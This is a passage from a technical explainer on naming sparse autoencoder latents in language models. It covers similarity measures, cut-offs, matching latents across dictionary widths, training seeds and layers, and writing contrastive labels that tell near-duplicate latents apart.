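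The formula also shows how latents with nearly identical decoder directions can have opposite effects. For example, if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the directions $\mathbf{u} + 0.1\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u} - 0.1\mathbf{v}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the rest of the model responds only to $\mathbf{v}$, their effects are exactly opposite. Real models are not linear, so $\mathbf{J}$ varies from one input to another and the calculation is only a guide.

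### Comparing the labels

The last measure is the cosine between text embeddings of the labels, the same measure used in the collision audit above. It needs only the labels, so it takes little compute and works for latents from any layer or model. However, any mistakes in the labels carry over to the neighbours. A latent that responds to "cup of" but has a label about wine and coffee would get neighbours about drinks.

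Embedding the texts on which a latent fires, instead of its label, avoids this problem. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this method to find hard negatives. They joined a latent's firing examples into one string, embedded it, and looked for passages with similar embeddings on which the latent didn't fire. Comparing the embedded strings of two latents would measure whether they fire on similar subjects. However, long excerpts could hide the difference between P1 and P2, since both kinds of period occur in the same sort of prose.

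### How far the measures disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. The proof uses two latents in each direction.

For the first case, suppose every activation vector is $z\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $z$ varies. Two latents have the same decoder direction, $\mathbf{g}$. One fires at strength $z$ when $0 < z \le 2$, and the other fires at strength $z$ when $z > 2$. Exactly one of them fires on any token with positive $z$, and it reconstructs the activation vector perfectly. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

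In the opposite case, every activation vector is $z(\mathbf{g}_1+\mathbf{g}_2)$, with $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ orthogonal. One latent has direction $\mathbf{g}_1$, the other has direction $\mathbf{g}_2$, and both fire at strength $z$. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

The proof shows that these cases are possible, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. In the first case, a standard encoder couldn't switch a latent off as the signal grows stronger. In the second, a sparsity penalty would favour merging the two latents, for the same reason that it causes absorption.

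A split by context is easier to build. Suppose a period adds $\mathbf{g}$ to the activation vector, the end of a sentence adds $\mathbf{c}_1$, and an abbreviation or number adds $\mathbf{c}_2$, all orthogonal unit vectors. P1 can have the encoder row $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{c}_1$ and P2 the row $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{c}_2$, each with an offset of −1. On a sentence-ending period, P1 has activation $2-1=1$ and P2 has $1-1=0$. On a period in an abbreviation, these values are swapped. If both latents have decoder direction $\mathbf{g}$, their decoder cosine is 1, their encoder cosine is 0.5, and every measure based on firing is 0.

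Something similar happens in trained dictionaries. Minder and colleagues worked with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Some latents had a near-zero decoder vector for one model, so they seemed to belong only to the other. Among these, they found 109 pairs of "twins", each made up of a chat-only and a base-only latent with a decoder cosine above 0.9.

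To check whether twins fire together, they counted the tokens on which one twin was strong (above 70% of the pair's maximum activation) and the other weak (below 30%), then divided by the number of tokens on which at least one was strong. By this measure, 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. Labels would have to distinguish these twins by context, since their directions are nearly the same.

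The 60% figure isn't a rate for ordinary SAEs, because the twins' directions belong to two different models and the figure excludes weak overlaps. It also depends on the training method. This crosscoder used a penalty like the one in the SAE loss above. When the researchers instead kept only the strongest activations in each batch, no chat-only latent had a twin of this kind.

The choice between matching by decoder cosine and matching by activations may matter less when comparing whole dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a test on an image model, with dictionaries from three training runs of each design. The researchers matched latents across runs once by decoder cosine and once by their activations on 50,000 images, and both methods ranked the designs in the same order of consistency. But a label depends on an individual match, and many individual matches can change while the average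 over thousands of latents stays the same.

### Choosing a cut-off

How similar must two latents be to count as neighbours? He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, started from the similarity that random directions would have. For $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the chance that any pair has a cosine above

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{12\ln F}{D}}$$

is about $2/F$. With $D = 4{,}096$, this gives 0.174 for 32,768 latents and 0.186 for 131,072. The formula is cautious. When they generated random directions, the largest cosines were only 0.09 and 0.10.

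They then compared these values with cosines from a real neighbourhood. Starting from a latent for historical events harmful to humanity, they collected 36 similar latents from three SAEs, on subjects such as wars, pandemics and financial crises. Even the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28, well above chance. However, this is only one neighbourhood, and the researchers used cosine to select its latents, so 0.28 is not a general cut-off. They also note that cosine does not directly measure similarity of meaning, although latents with high cosines tended to have similar interpretations.

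Absorption can push the cosine between related latents below such a cut-off. In the model that Suvorikova and colleagues use, the absorbing latent's direction is the specific feature plus $c$ times the general one, so its cosine with the general latent is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. For $c=0.2$ this is 0.20, which is barely above the chance level in *Llama Scope* and below 0.28.

The right cut-off also varies between dictionaries. In toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the average cosine between latents was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active latents per token. With too many or too few, latents mixed several features and became more alike. Setting the cut-off from the dictionary's own distribution of cosines is therefore safer. For example, keeping the most similar 0.1% of pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents leaves an average of 33 neighbours per latent.

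The alternative to a cut-off is to take a fixed number $k$ of nearest neighbours for every latent. This keeps the length of the explainer's prompt predictable, which matters because each neighbour with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens adds about 1,300 tokens. But a latent with no close relatives still gets $k$ neighbours, and the explainer may then fill the label with distinctions nobody needs. A cut-off returns no neighbours for such latents but can return hundreds for others.

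A long list of near neighbours could come from a feature that varies continuously. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs reduced their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. With 24 evenly spaced latents, adjacent ones would be 15 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. A latent's five nearest neighbours would all be close to one another, so its label would be more useful if it gave the latent's position on the circle. It is unclear how common this is in practice, because the SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points also varied in distance from the centre.

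A sensible compromise is to take the $k$ nearest latents that pass a cut-off, record when none pass, and flag any latent for which many more than $k$ pass.

### One latent, different neighbours

To see how the choice affects a label, suppose latent A fires on 1,000 tokens that refer to coffee as a drink. B is the latent from the Jaccard example, C and D are also invented, and all four fire at constant strength.

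| Latent | Fires on | Tokens | Shared with A | Decoder cosine | Jaccard | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Orders in cafés | 900 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| C | Coffee as a crop | 800 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | Espresso | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A's nearest neighbour is C by decoder cosine and B by Jaccard overlap. The contrastive label would be "coffee as a drink, not as a crop" with C as the neighbour, and might be "coffee as a drink, whether or not someone is ordering it" with B. Both labels are correct, but only the first helps a reader who has found two latents labelled "references to coffee". Activation similarity ranks B and D equally, although D fires only where A does and A doesn't fire on most of B's tokens. Containment, the share of one latent's tokens on which the other also fires, distinguishes B from D and is the natural starting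 point for finding parents.

| Purpose | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separating latents with the same or similar labels | Decoder cosine and label embeddings | Both can find pairs that never fire together, such as P1 and P2 |
| Deciding whether two latents are duplicates | Decoder cosine and activation similarity, both high | Duplicates must add the same vector in the same places |
| Finding a parent or child | Containment, then decoder cosine | Decoder cosine can recover some absorbed cases, where the parent is silent |
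| Explaining how two latents differ when someone switches them off | Causal similarity, on a shortlist | Similar directions can have different effects |
| Describing very frequent latents | Negative encoder and decoder cosines | These latents often form opposite pairs |

These choices are based on the definitions rather than on an experiment comparing finished labels. For contrastive labels, a simple precaution is to give the explainer both the few nearest latents by decoder cosine and the few nearest by Jaccard overlap. In the example, these would include both B and C.

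## Matching latents across dictionary widths, training runs and layers

A label describes one latent in one dictionary. Researchers who train a wider SAE on the same layer, repeat the training from a different random start (a different *seed*), or move to the next layer get a new set of latents. They have to match these to the old latents before they can carry any labels over. They can't match them by number, because shuffling an SAE's latents changes the numbering but not what the SAE computes, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

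### Four ways to match

Suppose an old dictionary has three latents, for periods, commas and question marks. A new one also has three, for periods that end a sentence, other periods (in abbreviations and numbers), and commas. These are invented decoder cosines between them:

| Old latent | Sentence-ending periods | Other periods | Commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Commas | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
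| Question marks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A good matching method should detect that the old latent for periods has split in two, the latent for commas has survived, and the latent for question marks has no counterpart.

*Nearest cosine* gives each old latent $i$ the new latent with the most similar decoder direction:

$$m(i)=\arg\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)$$

Here, searching from old to new matches the old latents for periods and question marks to the new latent for sentence-ending periods, and matches nothing to the new latent for other periods. Searching from new to old shows that the old period latent split in two, because it is the nearest old latent to both new period latents.

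*One-to-one assignment* lets each latent have only one partner, and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for problems such as assigning workers to jobs, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all. In the example, pairing periods with sentence-ending periods leaves question marks with the other periods, for a total of $0.90+0.95+0.10=1.95$. Pairing periods with the other periods and question marks with sentence-ending periods gives $0.80+0.95+0.60=2.35$, so the algorithm selects this pairing. The periods latent is left with its second-best match because its best match goes to the question-mark latent, which shouldn't be matched at all.

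*SAE Match*, from Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, is a one-to-one assignment designed for comparing layers. It applies to SAEs in which latent $i$ fires only if its encoder output exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$. These thresholds tend to grow through the model along with the size of the activation vectors. The researchers "fold" each threshold into the weights, multiplying the decoder direction by $\theta_i$ and dividing the encoder row and offset by it. This doesn't change the SAE's output. For the decoder, the objective is then

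$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i\big\|\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i-\theta'_{\pi(i)}\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\big\|^2$$

If the directions have length 1, expanding the square leaves terms in $\theta_i^2$ and $\theta_j'^2$ that are the same for every pairing. The method therefore maximises the sum of $\theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$, which gives latents with high thresholds more weight. If the thresholds are 2 for the old periods latent and the sentence-ending one, and 1 for the rest, the first pairing scores $3.6+0.95+0.1=4.65$ and the second $1.6+0.95+1.2=3.75$. Folding matches the periods latent with its best partner, but it matches the question-mark latent with the one for other periods, at a cosine of 0.10.

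*Optimal transport* drops the requirement that each latent have only one partner. In the version that Suvorikova and colleagues use, each latent has a share of the dictionary's total energy. A plan $P$ moves the energy of the old dictionary onto the new one, where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$:

$$\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij},\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

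Old latent $i$ has share $a_i$ and new latent $j$ has share $b_j$. The cost $c_{ij}=2(1-s_{ij})$ falls as their similarity $s_{ij}$ rises. Researchers usually add a small penalty that spreads the plan out slightly and makes it easier to compute.

In the example, suppose the old latents for periods, commas and question marks have 50%, 40% and 10% of the old energy, and the new latents for sentence-ending periods, other periods and commas have 45%, 15% and 40% of the new energy. With decoder cosines as the similarities, the best plan sends 70% of the old periods latent's energy to sentence-ending periods and 30% to other periods.

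| Method | Periods | Commas | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cosine | Sentence-ending periods | Commas | Sentence-ending periods |
| One-to-one assignment | Other periods | Commas | Sentence-ending periods |
| One-to-one with folding | Sentence-ending periods | Commas | Other periods |
| Optimal transport | 70% sentence-ending, 30% other | Commas | Sentence-ending periods |

Only optimal transport finds the split in a single pass, but it still matches the question-mark latent to a partner because it must assign all the energy. All four methods need a cut-off below which a match doesn't count. With a cut-off of 0.7, taking the nearest cosine match in both directions gives the right answer here.

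### Across dictionary widths

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a cut-off of this kind to find out what a wider dictionary adds. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In a method they call *stitching*, they inserted latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the stitched SAE probably represents the same thing twice.

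Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE separately. Latents whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. They called the first group *novel latents* and the second *reconstruction latents*. They chose the 0.7 cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs, through exploratory analysis.

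In one comparison of two SAEs, 657 latents in the wider SAE (43%) had low similarity to every latent in the narrower one. One of them fires on "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On texts where it fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher. No label from the narrower SAE can be right for such a latent. In contrast, two latents with a cosine of 0.99 fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar next words, so one label would do for both.

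Reconstruction latents are harder to name because they often don't match one-to-one. To swap latents between dictionaries without counting anything twice, the researchers linked each narrow latent to every wide latent whose similarity to it was above the cut-off, then replaced each connected group as a whole. In the punctuation example, this would put the old periods latent and its two successors in one group and the two comma latents in another. Some groups contained a wide latent that resembled several narrow ones, which suggests that the wide latent combines them.

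In their illustration, a narrow dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and a wide dictionary has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". If every combination links to its colour and its shape, all fifteen latents form a single group, and no old label fits any of the nine new latents. The links are also sensitive to the cut-off. If "blue" and "square" have orthogonal directions and equal weight, "blue square" has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}\approx0.71$ with each, just above the cut-off. A combination of three such features would have a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, although the narrow dictionary already has all three features.

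Cut-offs based on activations have a different weakness. Under an ideal split, as we saw, a child's activation similarity to its parent is the square root of its share of the parent's energy. The derivation is short. If the parent's energy is $m$ and child $i$ copies the parent on tokens that account for $m_i$ of it, the average product of their activations is $m_i$, so

$$\rho=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

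| Split | Similarity of each child to the parent | Children above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal children | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.89, 0.45 | 1 |
| Three equal children | 0.58 each | 0 |
| Eleven equal children | 0.30 each | 0 |

A child needs 49% of its parent's energy to pass a cut-off of 0.7 on activation similarity, so at most two children of an ideal split can pass, even though any others are just as much the parent's children. Leask and colleagues' cut-off doesn't have this problem because it applies to decoder cosine, and all the children of an ideal split have the parent's decoder direction. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, however, they found that decoder cosine and activation similarity agreed closely above a decoder cosine of 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. That would be unlikely if many of the close pairs came from lopsided splits. Doubling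 a very small dictionary may produce few such splits.

A transport plan needs no cut-off on activation similarity because it gives the share of a latent's energy that goes to each match. For the 80–20 split, it sends 80% of the parent's energy to one child and 20% to the other. It can also reveal absorption. Suppose an old dictionary has separate latents for words starting with "S" and for the word "short", and in the new dictionary the general latent no longer fires on "short" because the "short" latent has absorbed that part. If "short" accounted for 2% of the general latent's energy, the old and new general latents have an activation similarity of $\sqrt{0.98}\approx0.99$. Matching by similarity would copy the label "words starting with S" and miss the exception. The transport plan sends that 2% of the old general latent's energy to the new "short" latent.

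Suvorikova and colleagues prove both results only for the latents involved in the split or absorption, without the rest of the dictionary. In a full dictionary, every other latent can also take a share of the same energy, and a 2% share could easily be noise.

### Across training runs

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can match on fewer than half of their latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as *shared* if both runs of the algorithm gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

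Adding more runs raised the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The share of matched latents fell with wider dictionaries or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an activation penalty, like the one in the loss above, agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an activation penalty.

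The share of matched latents was almost the same under Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching, and most latents had the same partner under both. The exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was already paired with another latent, as in the punctuation example. One-to-one assignment is therefore adequate for measuring how much two dictionaries overlap, but naming depends on individual pairs, and labels go wrong for these exceptions.

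To test whether the unmatched latents, or *orphans*, are just noise, the researchers labelled every latent in two of the SAEs and gave each label a detection score, using 100 texts on which the latent fired and 100 on which it didn't. The average score was 0.72, and half of the labels scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but many orphans also scored well, so some of them fire on a recognisable kind of text for which the other run produced no latent.

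| Cosine | Label in the first run | Score | Label of its partner in the second run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words | 0.56 |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated place or institution names, usually in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 |
| 0.97 | Adverbs that express frequency | 0.94 | Adverbs indicating frequency | 0.99 |

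The table paraphrases three of their examples. They picked the low-cosine pairs to have a high score in the first run and a low one in the second, so these pairs don't show what is typical. In the first pair, the Hungarian algorithm forced a match between two unrelated latents, and copying either label to the other latent would be a mistake. In the last, the explainer described nearly the same latent in two slightly different ways, which anyone comparing the wording of the labels would count as a change.

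Even a good match can be asymmetric. Suvorikova and colleagues compared small SAEs with 64 latents, trained on TinyStories-1M from different seeds. Latent 21 in one and latent 13 in another respond most to the same tokens, "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the transport plan sent 98.75% of latent 21's energy to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's energy, and the rest came from other latents. A label that fits latent 21 may therefore be too narrow for latent 13. These percentages are for one topic and one strength of the spreading penalty, and the researchers warn that shares of energy don't establish that two latents have the same meaning.

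They also measured how much strong and weak latents contributed to the mismatch between runs in three larger models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M). The weakest latents, with about 10% of the total energy, contributed 28–40% of the mismatch. The strongest, with about half of the energy, contributed only 16–29%. Labels for strong latents are therefore more likely to carry over, and the weak latents in the new run need more checking.

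### Across layers

Matching latents across layers is also difficult because different layers may represent the same feature in different directions. But much of what is represented at one layer is still there at the next, because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, an attention block and a block of neurons (an MLP) take this vector as input and add their outputs to it.

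Paulo and colleagues used latent matching to check their labelling pipeline in the first version of their paper. They matched latents between layers of Gemma 2 9B with the Hungarian algorithm, then embedded the labels and measured how similar the matched latents' labels were. Very different labels for what is essentially the same latent in two neighbouring layers would mean the pipeline's labels were noisy. Labels agreed more between neighbouring residual-stream layers than between neighbouring MLP layers, as the model's structure would suggest. They concluded that, on a limited budget, it may be better to train wider SAEs on a few residual-stream layers than narrow ones on all of them. By the same reasoning, labelling latents from only a few of these layers would save effort.

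Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope. A language model classified the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents as describing the same thing, possibly the same thing, or different things. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, but the number began to rise after layer 10. From there, similarity faded gradually with distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers. Folding the thresholds improved the matches. Matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as using all the weights, while matching on encoder weights alone worked badly.

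The poor results in early layers may be partly due to the SAEs. The average number of active latents varied widely there, from 59 in layer 3 to 141 in layer 2, and choosing SAEs with more similar averages improved predictions of one layer's activations from the previous layer's latents. The researchers also point out that some latents have no one-to-one counterpart, so a method that requires one will match them incorrectly.

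The label comparison also used a generous standard, since the judge's instructions counted "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" as the same. Because many latents have vague or identical labels, some wrongly matched pairs will agree by accident. Giving the judge randomly paired latents as well would show how often this happens.

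Paulo and Belrose raise a more serious objection. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the success of Balagansky and colleagues probably depends on that choice. Sharing a seed didn't keep the latents in the same order, since pairing latents with the same index gave a high error. But it may have pushed the SAEs towards similar sets of latents. The label comparison on Gemma 2 9B also used Gemma Scope. Matches between layers could be considerably worse if the SAEs started from different seeds.

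Where a match exists, it helps to know whether the latent has come through the layer unchanged. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace this with *flow graphs*. For each residual-stream latent in a layer, they find its highest decoder cosine with the latents of three other SAEs: one for the residual stream before the layer, one for the MLP's output and one for the attention block's output. They distinguish four cases:

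| Cosine with previous residual stream | Cosine with MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | *Translated*: carried through the layer |
| High | High | *Processed*: already present, then modified |
| Low | High | *Newborn*: created in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by this method |

What counts as high differs by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, uncertain cases dominated about the first five layers. After layer 18, fewer latents came from the MLP and more from the previous residual stream, so later layers should offer more labels to carry over.

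To test whether these matches reflect the model's computation, the researchers removed a latent's supposed predecessor from the activation vector and checked whether the latent stopped firing. In the residual stream, removing the most similar latent worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. In the MLP or attention output, the two choices worked about equally well, so a flow graph is less reliable for identifying which latent in those blocks a newborn latent came from.

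The method needs SAEs whose decoder directions have the same number of entries. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs don't meet this condition, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own.

For layers that are far apart, decoder directions may not be comparable. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* instead compares the texts on which latents fire. It takes the tokens that activate each latent most strongly and weights them by activation strength. It then represents the tokens for both latents by their activation vectors in a single layer and calculates how to move one weighted set onto the other with the least total movement. Two latents can match without sharing any tokens if their tokens have similar activation vectors. The transport plan above moves energy between latents, whereas this method solves a separate transport problem for each pair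 of latents.

The paper reports better matches than methods based on decoder directions, including for latents that handle slightly different cases of adding digits. According to its theory, the method is certain to pick the right match only if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is more than twice the error in estimating the distances.

### Carrying names over

None of these studies tested a rule for naming matched latents, so the procedure below is reasoned from their results rather than measured.

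Start with the best candidates by decoder cosine in both directions, and discard pairs below a cut-off set for the two dictionaries. Then compute two percentages for each remaining pair from the transport plan: how much of the old latent's energy goes to the new one, and how much of the new latent's energy comes from the old one. With 75% as a provisional boundary between high and low, they suggest these names:

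| Old latent's energy that goes to the new | New latent's energy that comes from the old | Name for the new latent |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The old name |
| Low | High | The old name with a qualifier |
| High | Low | A broader name, with the old one recorded as part of it |
| Low | Low | A new name |

In the punctuation example, the commas latent scores 100% in both directions and keeps its name. The latent for sentence-ending periods receives 70% of the old periods latent's energy, which makes up 78% of its own energy. The latent for other periods receives the other 30%, which makes up all of its energy. Both are therefore named "periods" with a qualifier. Latent 13 in the TinyStories example falls in the third row and needs a broader name than latent 21.

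The cosine cut-off has to be applied first. All of the question-mark latent's energy goes to the new latent for sentence-ending periods, where it makes up 22% of the total. Without the cut-off, the third row would apply, and the new latent's name would wrongly include question marks. The cut-off prevents this because the cosine between the two latents is only 0.60.

A qualifier should state what restricts the new latent, as in "periods in abbreviations and numbers". "Periods (2)" would be unique but wouldn't help anyone understand the latent. If absorption has stopped the old latent from firing on a small part of what it used to cover, its name needs an exception. If a new latent matches several old ones, as "blue square" does, it should get its own name that mentions each of them.

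Before accepting an old name, a judge should test it on the new latent's texts. At the prices in the first section, this costs about thirty times as much as writing a new label. The reason to carry names over is that a reader comparing two dictionaries then sees the same words for the same thing, and a change in wording signals a change in the latent. If the budget is small, the judge could start with weak latents, pairs near the cut-off, and pairs whose second-best candidate is almost as good as the best.

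Labels should not contain layer numbers or version numbers, since a separate record can hold them. For an invented latent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Latent | Layer 12, residual stream, 32,768 latents, seed 2, release 1.1, latent 5071 |
| Label | "Periods in abbreviations and numbers" |
| Origin of label | Qualified from "periods", seed 1, release 1.0, latent 88 |
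| Match | Decoder cosine 0.80; energy shares 30% and 100%; corpus and date |
| Chain | One match from the first latent with this name |
| Test | Detection score of the label on this latent's own texts |

Recording the seed matters because two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same layer with different seeds, can share fewer than half of their latents. The corpus also matters because the energy shares depend on it. Without the release number, someone could apply old labels to a retrained dictionary without noticing that the latents they describe no longer exist.

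The chain is included because small changes add up. Suppose a name passes through a series of matches that each look good, with a decoder cosine of 0.90 (an angle of about 26 degrees). If every step turns in the same direction, the first and fourth latents are 78 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.22. If the changes are unrelated, the cosine with the first latent is multiplied by 0.9 at each match, falling to 0.59 after five matches and 0.35 after ten.

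Balagansky and colleagues found that chaining their layer-to-layer matches gave adequate results for nearby layers, particularly late in the model, but diverged from direct matching for layers further apart. Laptev and colleagues prefer chains, arguing that meanings change too much between distant layers for direct matching to work. Since each approach has a known weakness, it is safer to reuse a latent's name in a distant layer only when both lead to the same latent.

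In an invented chain through four layers, the first latent responds to plural nouns, the second to plural nouns that are subjects, the third to the position just before a plural verb, and the fourth to any context that calls for "are". Each latent resembles the one before it, and a judge might accept the label "plural nouns" for the second and perhaps the third, but the label is wrong for the fourth. The test should therefore always compare the latest latent with the first one that had the label, by checking that label against the latest latent's own texts. When the label fails, the explainer writes a new one, and the record keeps a link to the old one.

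## Writing labels that tell similar latents apart

An explainer can describe the difference between two latents only if its prompt contains evidence of that difference. The standard prompt for P1 marks only sentence-ending periods, so nothing in it shows that the label "periods" is too broad. A contrastive prompt adds *silent texts*, on which the latent doesn't fire. The source of these texts determines which mistakes the explainer can avoid.

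### What silent texts can teach

Random silent texts help the explainer ignore properties that are common across texts. If P1's excerpts and the random ones are all in English, English can't be what matters. But random texts seldom show how a latent differs from a close neighbour. Suppose P2 fires in one of every 50 texts on which P1 is silent. A prompt with five random silent texts has a $1-0.98^5\approx10\%$ chance of including one of these, so about 90% of prompts contain no evidence against the label "periods".

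Hard negatives, texts that resemble the firing ones but don't activate the latent, are more useful. Latent A in the earlier example fires on coffee as a drink. An embedding search like that of Minder and colleagues would probably return texts about growing coffee, and the explainer could then rule out the label "references to coffee". The search works less well for P1, because both kinds of period occur in the same sort of prose. These texts also don't identify the latent that fires in P1's place, so an explainer could use them to narrow the label but not to write "unlike P2".

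The third source is a named neighbour, specifically the texts where it fires and the latent being labelled doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on up to 50 such texts per latent, taken from latents with similar decoder directions. In a prompt, they would show the explainer the cases that the label "periods" gets wrong. However, they only show how the latent differs from that one neighbour. If the only counterexamples are abbreviations and numbers, the explainer can't learn from them that P1 also doesn't fire on exclamation marks.

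In many excerpts, both latents fire, but on different tokens. In "Dr. Patel left early.", P2 fires on the first period and P1 on the second. Requiring texts where P1 never fires would exclude this sentence, which is among the best evidence available because the subject and style are the same for both latents. It is better to keep such excerpts and mark each latent's tokens separately.

Firing and silent texts should also look alike in format. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found cues in the data that public pipelines use to test labels, which a simple rule can pick up without the label. In one fuzzing run stored on Neuronpedia, the firing examples are 17 tokens long and the strongest activation always falls on the ninth. In Delphi, the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the marks in the silent fuzzing examples are fixed in position and number. The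 same cues could mislead an explainer looking for any difference between two sets of texts. Cutting all excerpts to the same length and placing the marks in the same way would prevent this.

### Delphi's contrastive explainer

Delphi, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains, includes a ready-made contrastive prompt. According to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, the user sets the source of silent texts to FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. Delphi then embeds the firing and silent texts with a small embedding model and finds silent texts that are close in meaning to the firing ones. The setting also switches Delphi to its *ContrastiveExplainer*, which puts both kinds of text into one prompt to make the explainer less likely to name a property that the silent texts also have.

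The example in the documentation allows up to 15 firing and 5 silent texts. At 32 tokens each, that is 640 tokens, half the length of Paulo and colleagues' 40 excerpts, so including silent texts doesn't require a longer prompt. But five silent texts are a small sample. They may all show the same thing, for instance that the subject of the text is irrelevant, and include none on which a neighbouring latent fires. To separate two known near-duplicates, it would be better to fill some of the five places with texts on which only the neighbour fires.

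### Close negatives and labels in parts

A text on which a latent doesn't fire can contradict the latent's label only if the label fits the text. If the draft label for P1 is "periods", silent texts without periods are consistent with it, however many the explainer sees. "Dr. Patel called" contradicts it, because the text contains a period and P1 doesn't fire on it.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that machine-written labels tend to be too broad and to overlook *polysemanticity*, where one latent responds to several unrelated things. They test draft labels against negative sentences selected by similarity, which makes the sentences better at refuting a draft.

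They also replace the free-form sentence with a label made of separate components. This could help with P2, where "Periods in abbreviations and numbers" contains two claims. If abbreviations are much more common than numbers in the test texts, the label could score well even if the second claim were false. With separate components, a judge could test each claim on its own texts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) likewise gives one latent several descriptions, along with a polysemanticity score.

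The last part of their method is a tree-based explainer that refines labels over several rounds. Branching helps when the evidence allows more than one correction. For example, the label "periods" could become "periods that end a sentence" or "periods followed by a capital letter", and both fit most of P1's excerpts. Without branching, the explainer has to pick one before it gets a text that distinguishes them, such as "Dr. Patel".

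Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer both improve label quality, and that testing with close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. These results are the most direct support for contrastive labelling in language models, but they concern how well each label describes its own latent. They don't establish that two near-duplicates get labels that tell them apart.

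### Contrastive labels in vision models

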